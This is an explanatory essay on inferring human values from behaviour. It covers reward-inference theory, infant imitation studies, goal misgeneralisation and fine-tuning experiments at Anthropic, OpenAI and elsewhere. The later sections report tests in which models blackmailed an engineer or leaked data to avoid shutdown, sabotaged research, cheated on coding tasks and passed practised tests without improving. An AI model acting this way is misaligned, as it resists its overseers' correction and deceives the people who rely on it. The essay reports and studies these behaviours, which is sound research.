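Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by two things, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns a reward into a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and blunders. If the person's policy is π, then

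p(R) = π

The learner has to work backwards from π to p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as they can by assuming that the learner already knows the whole policy (what the person would do in every situation) and how the environment works.

Even so, any reward function at all remains possible. For any R, there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces π, so the pair fits. These are some of the pairs that fit a driver who stops for pedestrians:

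| Planner | Reward | What a machine serving this reward well would do |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly sensible, with some human errors | The driver's real values | Stop for people more reliably than the driver does |
| Handles any reward as the planner above would handle its reverse | The driver's real values with every sign reversed | Run people over |
| Ignores the reward and drives as the driver drives | Zero everywhere | Anything |
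| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver would do, 0 for anything else | Copy the driver, errors included |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver would do, 0 for anything else | Anything the driver wouldn't do |

On the second line, the driver wants to hit pedestrians but is so bad at doing so that they always stop. This explanation is absurd, but it predicts every movement of the car exactly as well as the true one.

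Scientists face a similar problem when two theories make all the same predictions, and they usually choose the simpler one or don't choose at all. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the theorem, points out that this choice doesn't matter in practice if we only want predictions. But the choice between preferences matters a great deal, because a machine that acts on R does the opposite of one that acts on −R.

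### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right pair

The main theorem rules out the natural response, which is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of something. The proof has three steps.

1. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that fits the policy. A program can get from the pair to the policy by applying p to R, which takes very little extra code. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair.
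2. A program that has the policy needs only a few more lines to build any of the last three pairs in the table. It can wrap the policy in a planner that ignores its input and attach a reward of zero, or it can write a reward that gives 1 for a match with the policy and attach "choose the highest". So these pairs are within some small constant, c, of the simplest possible.
3. To turn the true pair into its reverse, a program needs only two minus signs. Their complexities therefore also differ by at most c.

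Suppose the simplest explanation of a driver's actions takes a million characters of code and the wrapping takes 200. Then the explanation in which the driver wants nothing takes at most 1,000,200 characters.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could rig a language so that the true pair had a one-character name. The theorem therefore covers only "reasonable" languages, where operations like applying a function or reversing a sign take little code to write. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but every ordinary one qualifies.

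There is no reason to expect a stricter weighing of simplicity to favour the true values. The usual formula halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so a ten-bit difference would make one pair about a thousand times likelier than another. But "choose the highest" is no shorter than "choose the lowest", and a penalty for hitting people is no shorter than a bonus for it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would reject it. Their evidence is that human errors are specific and irregular in size. For instance, an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree with each other, and with their earlier selves, about which choices are rational. The conjecture is plausible, but the theorem doesn't depend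 on it, because even a very simple true pair would be tied with its reverse.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the degenerate pairs close to the minimum. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the last three pairs in the table, but one could build others that split the complexity in whatever proportion the rule requires. Lazzati and Metelli's cautious choice also stops working once the reverse of the driver's concern for people is on the list, because stopping at midnight and driving on could then each lose 999 points.

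### Which objections answer the theorem

Observing people in more environments doesn't by itself reveal their values. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner already knows what the driver would do on every road, icy or dry, and still can't identify the driver's values. Amin and Singh's result assumes that the agent is optimal, and Cao and colleagues' assumes that it is noisily rational with a known amount of noise. Given such an assumption, more environments narrow down the reward. They can also expose a bad assumption, because there may be no single reward that fits the agent's behavior in all of them. But they can't expose an assumption that is exactly reversed, because someone who pursues −R exactly backwards acts the same in every environment as someone who pursues R.

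A more serious objection is that people work out what others want all the time. If a man with his arms full of books walks into a closed cupboard door, anyone watching can tell he wanted it open. Tan, Mann and colleagues give a machine a similar ability in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. They model the person as a planner who looks only part of the way ahead, acts, and then plans again, so the machine can infer a goal even from actions that fail.

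Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can infer each other's values from behaviour. But their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so they conclude that people must be relying on shared "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation alone. That seems logically right. People's success is still encouraging, because it shows that assumptions good enough for daily life exist and that most people share them. The theorem rules out learning values from behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that the missing assumptions are hard to supply.

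Asking the drivers why they stopped would not get around the theorem, because their answers are also behaviour and a complete policy includes them. On the reversed account, the driver wants to hit pedestrians and mislead the interviewer, and fails at both. To count the answers as evidence, the learner has to assume that people mostly tell the truth about their aims and have some idea what those are. This is a modest requirement, since few assumptions about people are safer than that they don't generally want the reverse of everything they say and do.

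The theorem is only about policies, so it does not cover evidence from inside the demonstrator. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and be relying on his manner, which suggests he has the tens. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show which she wants, since one version estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, while the other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are bad.

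So two people with the same policy can differ internally, and the difference is evidence about what they want. The theorem, as stated, does not cover this kind of evidence. But someone still has to establish that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" in the program really estimates the chance of winning, and a brain has no labels. Interpreting these internal differences therefore also takes assumptions, but they are about how a mechanism works, and researchers can test them in other ways.

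The last objection is that assuming some rationality is reasonable, which is true, and most successful work depends on it. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players that fixes the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing, and can then infer what the players believe about where to serve. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot requests extra demonstrations about things it is unsure of. It assumes the person chooses carefully with respect to whatever it asked about, and much less carefully with respect to everything else. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), which infers intentions from a handful of demonstrations, compares the observed plan with others that a rational demonstrator could have chosen. In each case the assumption is sensible and the extra evidence helps, but either would be of little use alone.

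Even a slightly wrong assumption of this kind can also lead to badly wrong conclusions about a person's values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth. A model that wrongly assumes the person enjoys boredom still predicts 99% of the days correctly.

### With unlimited data

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, reached much the same conclusion without the theorem. In what he called the easy goal inference problem, we have unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and we must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considered the problem wide open, even though it removes every practical difficulty of collecting data.

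He argues that if we only want a machine to do as well as the person, the table is enough, since the machine can look up what the person would do. Inferring values is useful when the machine should do *better*, and for that it must discard the person's mistakes and keep the rest. What counts as a mistake depends on the model of human error, so that model determines what the machine will pursue. We usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but that can't improve this one, because the table already predicts the person perfectly without marking which entries are mistakes.

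Christiano acknowledges that the argument is weaker in a narrow enough domain, where people behave nearly rationally and a crude model of their errors is about right. In the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Christiano expects the approach to work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company, where people's choices have consequences far outside any simple domain.

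A company has an easier problem if it only wants its car to stop at crossings about as reliably as a good driver. It can record drivers at midnight as well as at half past eight, ask them why they stopped, and assume that they are not trying to run people over and failing. If it wants the car to be safer than its drivers, it also has to decide which parts of their driving were mistakes.

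## Copying the form of good conduct without its purpose

A system that learns from demonstration can copy what people do without learning why they do it. Suppose a self-driving car learns from drivers who wait three seconds at a crossing outside a school, which is long enough for hurrying children to cross. If the car copies the three-second wait, it will drive into a man with a walking frame who needs twenty seconds. The drivers made no mistakes and the car reacted to the right cue, but it did not learn that they were waiting for people to finish crossing.

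"Wait three seconds" and "wait until the crossing is clear" fit the recordings equally well, so this is a kind of underdetermination. It differs from being unable to tell concern for pedestrians from fear of a fine, because those are both aims, while "wait three seconds" is only an action of a fixed length.

### Imitation and emulation

Psychologists who study how children and animals learn distinguish imitation, which is copying an action, from emulation, which is achieving the same result by any means that works. A girl who has seen her father crack a walnut in a door hinge imitates him if she cracks hers in a hinge too, and emulates him if she uses a hammer.

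Behaviour cloning is imitation in this sense. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to produce emulation, but it can learn a reward for doing whatever the demonstrator would do, which amounts to imitation. Engineers call both methods imitation learning, which obscures the difference.

Emulation isn't always better. A cook who follows a recipe and boils kidney beans hard for ten minutes is safe without knowing why. If they decide that the aim is soft beans and leave them in a slow cooker all day instead, they may be poisoned, because the boiling also destroys a toxin. Rules of conduct can work the same way. A machine might conclude that the aim of requiring a second signature is to get a payment approved, and find a quicker way to get approval that bypasses this safeguard against fraud.

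### Infants and the lamp

In 1988 Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult who leaned forward and switched on a light box with his forehead. It is the best-known experiment on the difference between copying an action's form and copying its purpose. A week later almost 70% of the babies used their foreheads too, though using a hand would have been much easier. None of the babies in a comparison group, who hadn't seen the adult do it, used their foreheads.

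Gergely, Bekkering and Király varied the head-touch experiment in 2002. In one version the adult's hands were free. In the other she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself, so she had an obvious reason for not using her hands. *Beyond rational imitation*, by Király, Csibra and Gergely, restates the finding that 69% of the infants copied the head touch when her hands were free and 21% did when her hands were occupied.

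Gergely and colleagues called this rational imitation. On their account, infants who saw that the adult's hands were free supposed she had some reason for using her head, and copied her. Infants who saw the blanket understood that she had no choice, and used their own hands. *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, a comparison of humans with apes, describes such responses as guided mainly by unobservable things such as intentions and causes. If that is right, children barely over a year old already distinguish an action from its purpose.

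Later work reproduced the result but cast doubt on the explanation. *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* (Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues, 2012) tested whether infants copied less because a woman wrapped to the neck in a blanket distracted them. The study first repeated the original conditions and found similar figures. When the adult's hands were free, 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch, compared with 4 of 14 when she wore the blanket. In a new condition, the adult also wore the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up, during which she played with the infant by kicking a ball. This made it more obvious that her hands were occupied, so rational imitation predicts little copying, but 11 of 15 infants copied the head touch.

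They also tried the reverse, leaving the adult's hands free and putting two red smiley faces on the table. Copying fell to 8 out of 15 infants, as expected if the faces distracted them, but the drop was too small to be statistically significant. In a group of 15, each infant accounts for about seven percentage points.

Paulus and colleagues proposed instead that infants may copy movements that match what their own bodies do. An infant who leans forward to touch a lamp with its head usually puts its hands on the table for support, and the adult did this only when her hands were free. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that Paulus's results have other explanations, and Beisert and colleagues point out that posture can't account for the infants who copied the adult in the familiar blanket.

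Two of the original researchers have since revised their account. Király and colleagues acknowledge that the account treated copying as evidence of rational inference in one condition and not copying as evidence of it in the other, so no result could have counted against it. They also stress that every infant in the 2002 experiment used its hands at some point, typically first, so all of them emulated and some went on to imitate as well. They now think infants take a demonstration addressed to them, with eye contact and speech, as a lesson in how people do things. In their own experiment, infants copied the odd action only after a demonstration of that kind.

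Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested 63 children and found no significant difference in how often they copied an adult's head touch when her hands were visible and when they were covered. About half copied it in a laboratory, and 42% did at home or in day care. The study is limited as evidence against the original result because the adult gave no sign of being cold, and only 10 of the 30 children in the laboratory saw her hands.

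So even with babies, who have aims of their own, selective copying doesn't show that the learner has understood the reason for an action. The design is still good for testing machines. The experimenter keeps the action the same, changes the circumstances so that the reason for it disappears, and checks whether the learner still copies it. Beisert and colleagues improved the design by changing something that shouldn't affect a learner who understands the reason, and checking whether the learner's copying changed anyway.

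Learners might copy a step even when they understand that it is unnecessary. Király and colleagues cite research by Kenward in which preschool children copied steps they had already discovered were unnecessary, because they thought those steps were the proper way of doing things.

### An agent that followed its partner the wrong way

An artificial agent at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, failed a test of this kind. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) describes a simulated world in which the agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from one run to the next. It gains reward for reaching the correct next sphere and loses reward for reaching a wrong one. During training, it shared the world with an expert that always visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the expert and did well.

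The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it just as closely, even though it could observe that it was losing reward, and ended up with less than it would have earned by moving at random. An agent that aimed to visit the spheres in the correct order would have followed the anti-expert to the first wrong sphere or two, then responded to the penalty by exploring for itself.

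This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The agent still steered around obstacles and kept up with its partner. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. That was an ordinary loss of competence, which is much easier to notice.

Goal misgeneralisation also differs from specification gaming, where a system exploits a badly chosen reward. Here the reward was correct, and the agent learned by reinforcement, not behaviour cloning, with its partner as a live demonstrator. But as long as the partner was an expert, following it earned exactly as much reward as visiting the spheres in the right order. A correct reward therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner will learn the demonstrator's purpose rather than just copy its path.

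The example is more informative because nobody set out to produce it. According to DeepMind (2022), the behaviour turned up in earlier work on cultural transmission, meaning how agents learn from one another. The Alignment Forum post *more examples of goal misgeneralization* lists it among the cases found "in the wild", as opposed to those that researchers had to induce.

Shah and colleagues suggest training with more varied partners, including unreliable ones. That should work for the spheres task, since an agent that has trained with bad partners has a reason to attend to its reward. But this approach depends on someone thinking of bad partners in advance, and on the reward being correct even when the demonstrator is wrong.

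### ChatGPT's manner without its knowledge

In 2023, some language models learned the form of good answers without the substance. Many groups were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reporting that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) did the same in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and up to 150 million tokens of conversation. Paid evaluators who didn't know which model wrote each answer rated about 70% of the imitator's answers at least as good as ChatGPT's.

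The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style thoroughly. For comparison, the last column shows how closely a second answer from ChatGPT matched its first.

| | LLaMA before copying | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT gave one | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT gave one | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative | 57% | 98% | 98% |

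Imitating ChatGPT did not improve the models' knowledge. On a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before imitation training and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. When asked how one family of learning algorithms improves on another, the imitator gave a confident overview and a tidy list in which every claimed difference was wrong. The raters, who mostly weren't experts and had little time, tended to miss such errors.

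Narrow copying worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test, its score rose to 27. The imitators also picked up ChatGPT's caution, producing less abusive text and declining questionable requests in much the same way. The manner of a well-behaved assistant is therefore among the easiest things to copy, which makes it weak evidence that a model has learned the values behind it.

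Those results are out of date in one important respect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples made with its reasoning model R1, most of which included the working as well as the answer. The smaller models became far better at competition mathematics, and one outperformed the same base model trained directly by reinforcement learning. Training a small model on a large one's written reasoning has since become routine.

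Imitation can therefore transfer real ability, at least when the examples contain the steps and the learner already knows enough to follow them. In mathematics, a developer can also discard any example that ends in the wrong answer, but no one has an answer key for checking the reasoning behind a moral judgement.

### Ten thousand correct refusals

In May 2026, Anthropic published experiments testing whether copying good behaviour transfers. The year before, it had put models from several companies into invented dilemmas and found that some, including its own Claude 4 models, would, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to know why the Claude models behaved this way.

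The researchers concluded that the safety training had a gap. Nearly all of it consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests gave the model control of tools such as an email account. They think the model, in a setting its training hadn't covered, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

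Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4 by training it on examples of good behaviour in similar situations. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could reach it by unethical means, such as sabotaging a competing system. They kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the AI did not act unethically, and fine-tuned the model on them. Its rate of misbehaviour in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

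In many of those transcripts, the AI ignored the chance to cheat and carried on with its legitimate work. A learner can match such an answer without noticing that there was anything to refuse. So the researchers gave Claude an extra instruction when producing the answers, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, and removed it before training. The AI still declined to cheat in every transcript they kept, but it now tended to discuss its ethical obligations while doing so. With the best of these instructions, misconduct fell to about 3%.

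The last set of examples looked quite different from the tests. In these, a user has the dilemma and asks for advice, while the AI has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. One user, a security architect for a power grid, wonders whether to let automated defences cut off more of the network without waiting for human approval. Claude suggests ways to respond faster within the existing limit and leaves the choice of a new limit to the people responsible for the grid.

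| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Correct refusals in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasons and more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The summary at the top of Anthropic's post rounds the last figure to zero. Training on the advice worked as well as training on a set 28 times its size that Kutasov and colleagues had built to resemble the tests. It also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. This result matters more because a model can pass a test it has practised for without improving in general. Something like this seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on scenarios resembling the tests and hardly ever blackmailed anyone in them. In situations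 far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than later models that had not trained that way.

In other work at Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues trained models without giving them conversations to copy. They used documents discussing Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs that explained the characters' reasons as well as describing their actions. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe, which suggests that the training was incomplete. This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later release.

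### Identical cheeses, different values

In a related experiment, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of explanation by adding a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on many generated documents discussing the specification its developers want it to follow. It then learns from demonstrations.

Their toy example uses chat transcripts in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. Someone could have those preferences because they value affordable things, because they value American things, or just because they like cream cheese. The researchers wrote a specification for each of the first two explanations and trained a separate copy of a small Llama model on documents about each specification. They then trained both copies on the same cheese transcripts.

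The two copies ended up with different values. The one trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents without the cheese transcripts had a weaker effect, so the demonstrations strengthened each value even though they could not have specified it.

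This is a very clear demonstration of underdetermination in a language model and of a way around it. It is consistent with the theorem that behaviour alone can't reveal values, because the deciding information came from outside the behaviour. The method works just as well with a bad explanation as with a good one.

Li and colleagues then tried their method on misconduct of the kind Anthropic had been testing for. The model runs a company's email, learns that it is about to be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. Their specification explained why fear of being shut down distorts judgement, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations with no tools. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models without the documents, using demonstrations that included written reasoning.

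| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate of misconduct | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents first, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows. The documents make a very large difference for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, demonstrations with reasoning had already removed most of the misconduct, and the documents only halved what was left.

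More demonstrations narrow the gap further. Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. The documents helped at every size, and let Qwen3 reach the same result with about a tenth as many reasoned demonstrations. But with the largest sets, reasoned demonstrations alone caught up on Qwen3, and both methods brought misconduct so close to zero that the test was too easy to show which was better. On this evidence, the documents may mainly reduce the number of demonstrations needed, though a harder test could still show a difference between the methods.

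### Does explanation beat demonstration?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best. This is plausible because an answer that includes its reason fits far fewer explanations than one that doesn't. If a model does its work without sabotaging it and doesn't say why, it may disapprove of sabotage, fear discovery, or not have noticed the opportunity. Similarly, a driver who says "I'm waiting for him to get across" is not just following a rule to wait three seconds.

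But an answer that states its reasons is still a demonstration. The model learns to predict the reasons in the same way as the rest of the answer, so the experiments with transcripts showed that fuller demonstrations beat sparser ones, not that explanation beat demonstration. Only the constitution documents, the stories and Li and colleagues' extra stage taught the reasons in another way, and those worked best together with demonstrations.

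It is also uncertain whether the reasons caused the improvement. In the last step of producing the advice, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When they left out that step, misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. The answers before rewriting were also advice about ethical dilemmas, so they presumably gave reasons too. Either the quality of the reasons matters a great deal, or the rewriting changed something other than the reasons. The number of examples, at least, doesn't explain the earlier gap between bare and reasoned refusals, because repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set gave similar results.

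Li and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using three specifications with the same five rules. One gave the rules alone, another explained the values behind them, and the third added detailed subrules until it was as long as the explained version. Explanations and subrules both reduced misconduct. Explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing models from reinterpreting their own safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. So reasons help, but much of the benefit may come from saying more about what one wants, in whatever form.

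The results are evidence against the view that the model learned only to talk like someone with principles, as the ChatGPT imitators learned to sound like someone who knew the answer. The tests scored what the model did with its tools, and advice given in ordinary chats changed those actions, stopping the blackmail. The model may still have learned something like "in a scene with a temptation, be the upright character", which would work only where it recognises the scene.

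Anthropic designed the scenarios, generated the training data with its own models and measured the results. Li and colleagues worked in its fellowship programme, though they studied another company's models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful behaviour their tests don't cover, and that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. Outside researchers could test these models as Beisert and colleagues tested the babies, by changing details that shouldn't matter to a model that has understood the reasons.

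### Good behaviour that spreads through reinforcement

Work at OpenAI suggests that a model can learn a general tendency to behave well without examples to copy. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote realistic conversations meant to call for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. The model wrote its own answers and received reward for meeting the criteria.

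In the most informative experiment, these conversations made up 5% of the training and all of them concerned health. The comparison model had the same amount of training, with standard material in place of that 5%. The researchers then ran 19 tests unrelated to health. The health-trained model did better on 17 of them and significantly worse on one, and its average score over all 19 was 11 percentage points higher. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, although it was never rewarded for honest coding in those conversations.

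A control shows that the reward mattered more than the material. Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same kind of conversations, covering all their subjects, but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the intended traits. They found no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the intended traits improved results on seven. Training a model on good situations seems to teach it little unless the training also identifies which responses were good and in what way.

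This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour spreads to others. It also complicates the idea that a model needs to be told the reasons for good conduct, since nobody gave this model an essay on why honesty matters. But the lists described quite precisely what made an answer good, so the model still got information about the purpose through the grader's scores. Anthropic's 10,000 refusals, by contrast, only had to pass a check that the AI hadn't given in to temptation. The two studies used different models, methods and tests, so comparing their figures can't show whether reinforcement works better than copying. Kutasov and colleagues also report that their scenarios had similar effects when used for reinforcement.

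How far the behaviour generalised is debatable. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that tests of deception and of cheating at code may both depend on the same underlying honesty that the health conversations rewarded. They regard this more as their hypothesis than as an objection to it, which is fair, since we would want a model to learn a general trait. But this possibility also makes the results weaker evidence about virtues the training didn't cover.

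The trained models were also harder to corrupt. After further fine-tuning on bad medical advice, a model trained on the full range of subjects scored 0.07 lower on a set of questions about alignment, while a comparison model scored 0.46 lower. But the comparison model had received none of the reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

Part of the improvement could still be only in form, because a model can look careful just by refusing. The model trained on the full range refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, against 13.2% for its comparison model, and its refusal rate in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. To check this, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on questions both had answered. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so most of what it learned must have been something other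 than refusing.

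## Mistaking demonstrators' errors for their preferences

A learner that infers people's goals from their actions can get those goals wrong when the actions were mistakes. If a driver brakes late because she is tired, a car learning from her may infer that she prefers braking late. Since the car doesn't get tired, it may then brake late more reliably than she does.

Every demonstrator makes mistakes, so inverse reinforcement learning needs an assumption about how mistakes arise. The theorem about planners and rewards showed that this assumption can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

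### Noisy rationality

The usual assumption is that people make random errors, and make costly ones less often than cheap ones. The probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s, and β measures how consistent they are. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best action. Researchers call this model noisy rationality or Boltzmann rationality.

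With two options, the probability of choosing each depends only on the difference in their values. If someone picks the first option with probability p, the formula implies that it is worth ln(p / (1 − p)) / β more to them than the second.

If β = 1 and braking early is worth 2.2 points more to a driver than braking late, the formula predicts that she will brake early on 90% of approaches and late on the other 10%. A learner that sees those frequencies calculates the difference in value as ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2, which is correct, so her random slips don't distort its estimate.

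Suppose she has the same preference, but tiredness makes her brake late on 80% of approaches. The learner calculates ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.4 and infers that she prefers braking late. More recordings would strengthen this mistaken inference. A car trained by behaviour cloning would brake late on 80% of approaches, and a car that maximised the inferred reward would brake late on every approach.

Systematic errors cause the problem, and psychologists have found many. People overvalue immediate rewards, underestimate how long work will take, and overestimate their control over chance. Muni, Derman and colleagues add in *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?* that people are sensitive to risk and let past experience influence their decisions, neither of which standard imitation methods account for.

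### The doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Her route makes little sense whether she prefers the café or the doughnut shop, because another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started. A learner that assumes noisy rationality has to attribute at least part of her route to chance.

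Temptation better explains why Alice sets out for the café but stops for a doughnut. In hyperbolic discounting, a common model of temptation, people value a reward that is d minutes away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full worth, where k sets the strength of the effect. Suppose k = 1, and Alice values a doughnut at 10 and the café meal at 16. The doughnut shop is five minutes from her home, and the café is two minutes further on. At home, the doughnut is worth 10/6 ≈ 1.7 and the meal 16/8 = 2, so she heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 10 and the meal 16/3 ≈ 5.3, so she goes in. Ordinary discounting can't produce this switch, because it shrinks both rewards by the same factor for each minute of delay.

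Alice doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth, who has similar tastes, does foresee it, and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that compares many hypothetical people, who differ in what they want, what they believe, how randomly they act and how easily they give in to temptation. It weights each person by how well they explain the observed route. From Alice's walk, the program infers that she either acts very randomly or gave in to temptation. If she gave in, the café must be worth more to her than the doughnuts, but not so much more that she would have resisted them.

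In a harder case, someone eats doughnuts on two trips out of three and takes Beth's detour to the café on the other. Without temptation in the model, the inference is that this person prefers doughnuts and the detour was noise. With temptation included, the program gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café.

That result is modest. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so the human judges were about evenly split. Their judgement was the only standard available, since Alice is an invented character with no true preferences to check against. The program also treats what someone prefers from a distance as their real preference and the temptation they feel at the shop door as a bias. Most people would probably agree, but Alice's behaviour doesn't show whether that assumption is correct.

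### Misunderstanding the person's situation

A model is misspecified when the explanations it allows don't include the true one. It can leave out factors other than willpower, such as what a person knows or remembers. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If the learner assumes the person knew it was closed, it may infer that they wanted a walk. If it doesn't account for forgetting, it may infer that someone who keeps forgetting their passwords wants to reset them.

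The demonstrator may also know more than the learner. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) points out that medical records leave out things the clinician could observe, which can make good decisions look poor and the inferred rewards misleading. The paper calculates the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. This can show where a record may be incomplete, although the smallest change doesn't necessarily match what the clinician observed.

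Even deciding what counts as an action requires a theory of the person. Steinhardt and Evans describe a pilot who is attacked in the cockpit and hits back by reflex. Whoever writes the software that labels actions in a video of the attack has to decide whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values.

Long-term plans are hard to infer because the record of a person's behavior often leaves out the goal. Internet companies hold short records of many people, which might show someone reading course notes every night but not the exam or the job that followed. If the learner infers that the person simply likes reading course notes, as in the earlier case of the boring 99-day task, it will predict that they will keep reading even when a shortcut to the goal appears.

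Steinhardt and Evans also simulated procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper, loses 1 point for doing the work, and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that assumes noisy rationality assigns a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally writes it, the model treats her behavior over all nine days as random, and its estimate of the paper's value to her returns roughly to where it started. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the paper. An assistant that relied on the first model might have helped her drop the paper on day six.

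A richer model fixes that case, but it's less clear what would fix the case of Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well in many imaginable circumstances. Steinhardt and Evans think people reject that theory because of what they know about addiction, and that this knowledge is hard to formalize as an assumption.

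### When a small modelling mistake matters

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters a lot whether a small error in the model makes the inferred reward slightly wrong or completely wrong.

Getting β wrong is harmless. If a person is twice as consistent as the learner assumes, the learner infers their true reward doubled, which changes none of the choices. (It would matter to a machine that added up several people's rewards, because the most consistent person would count for most.)

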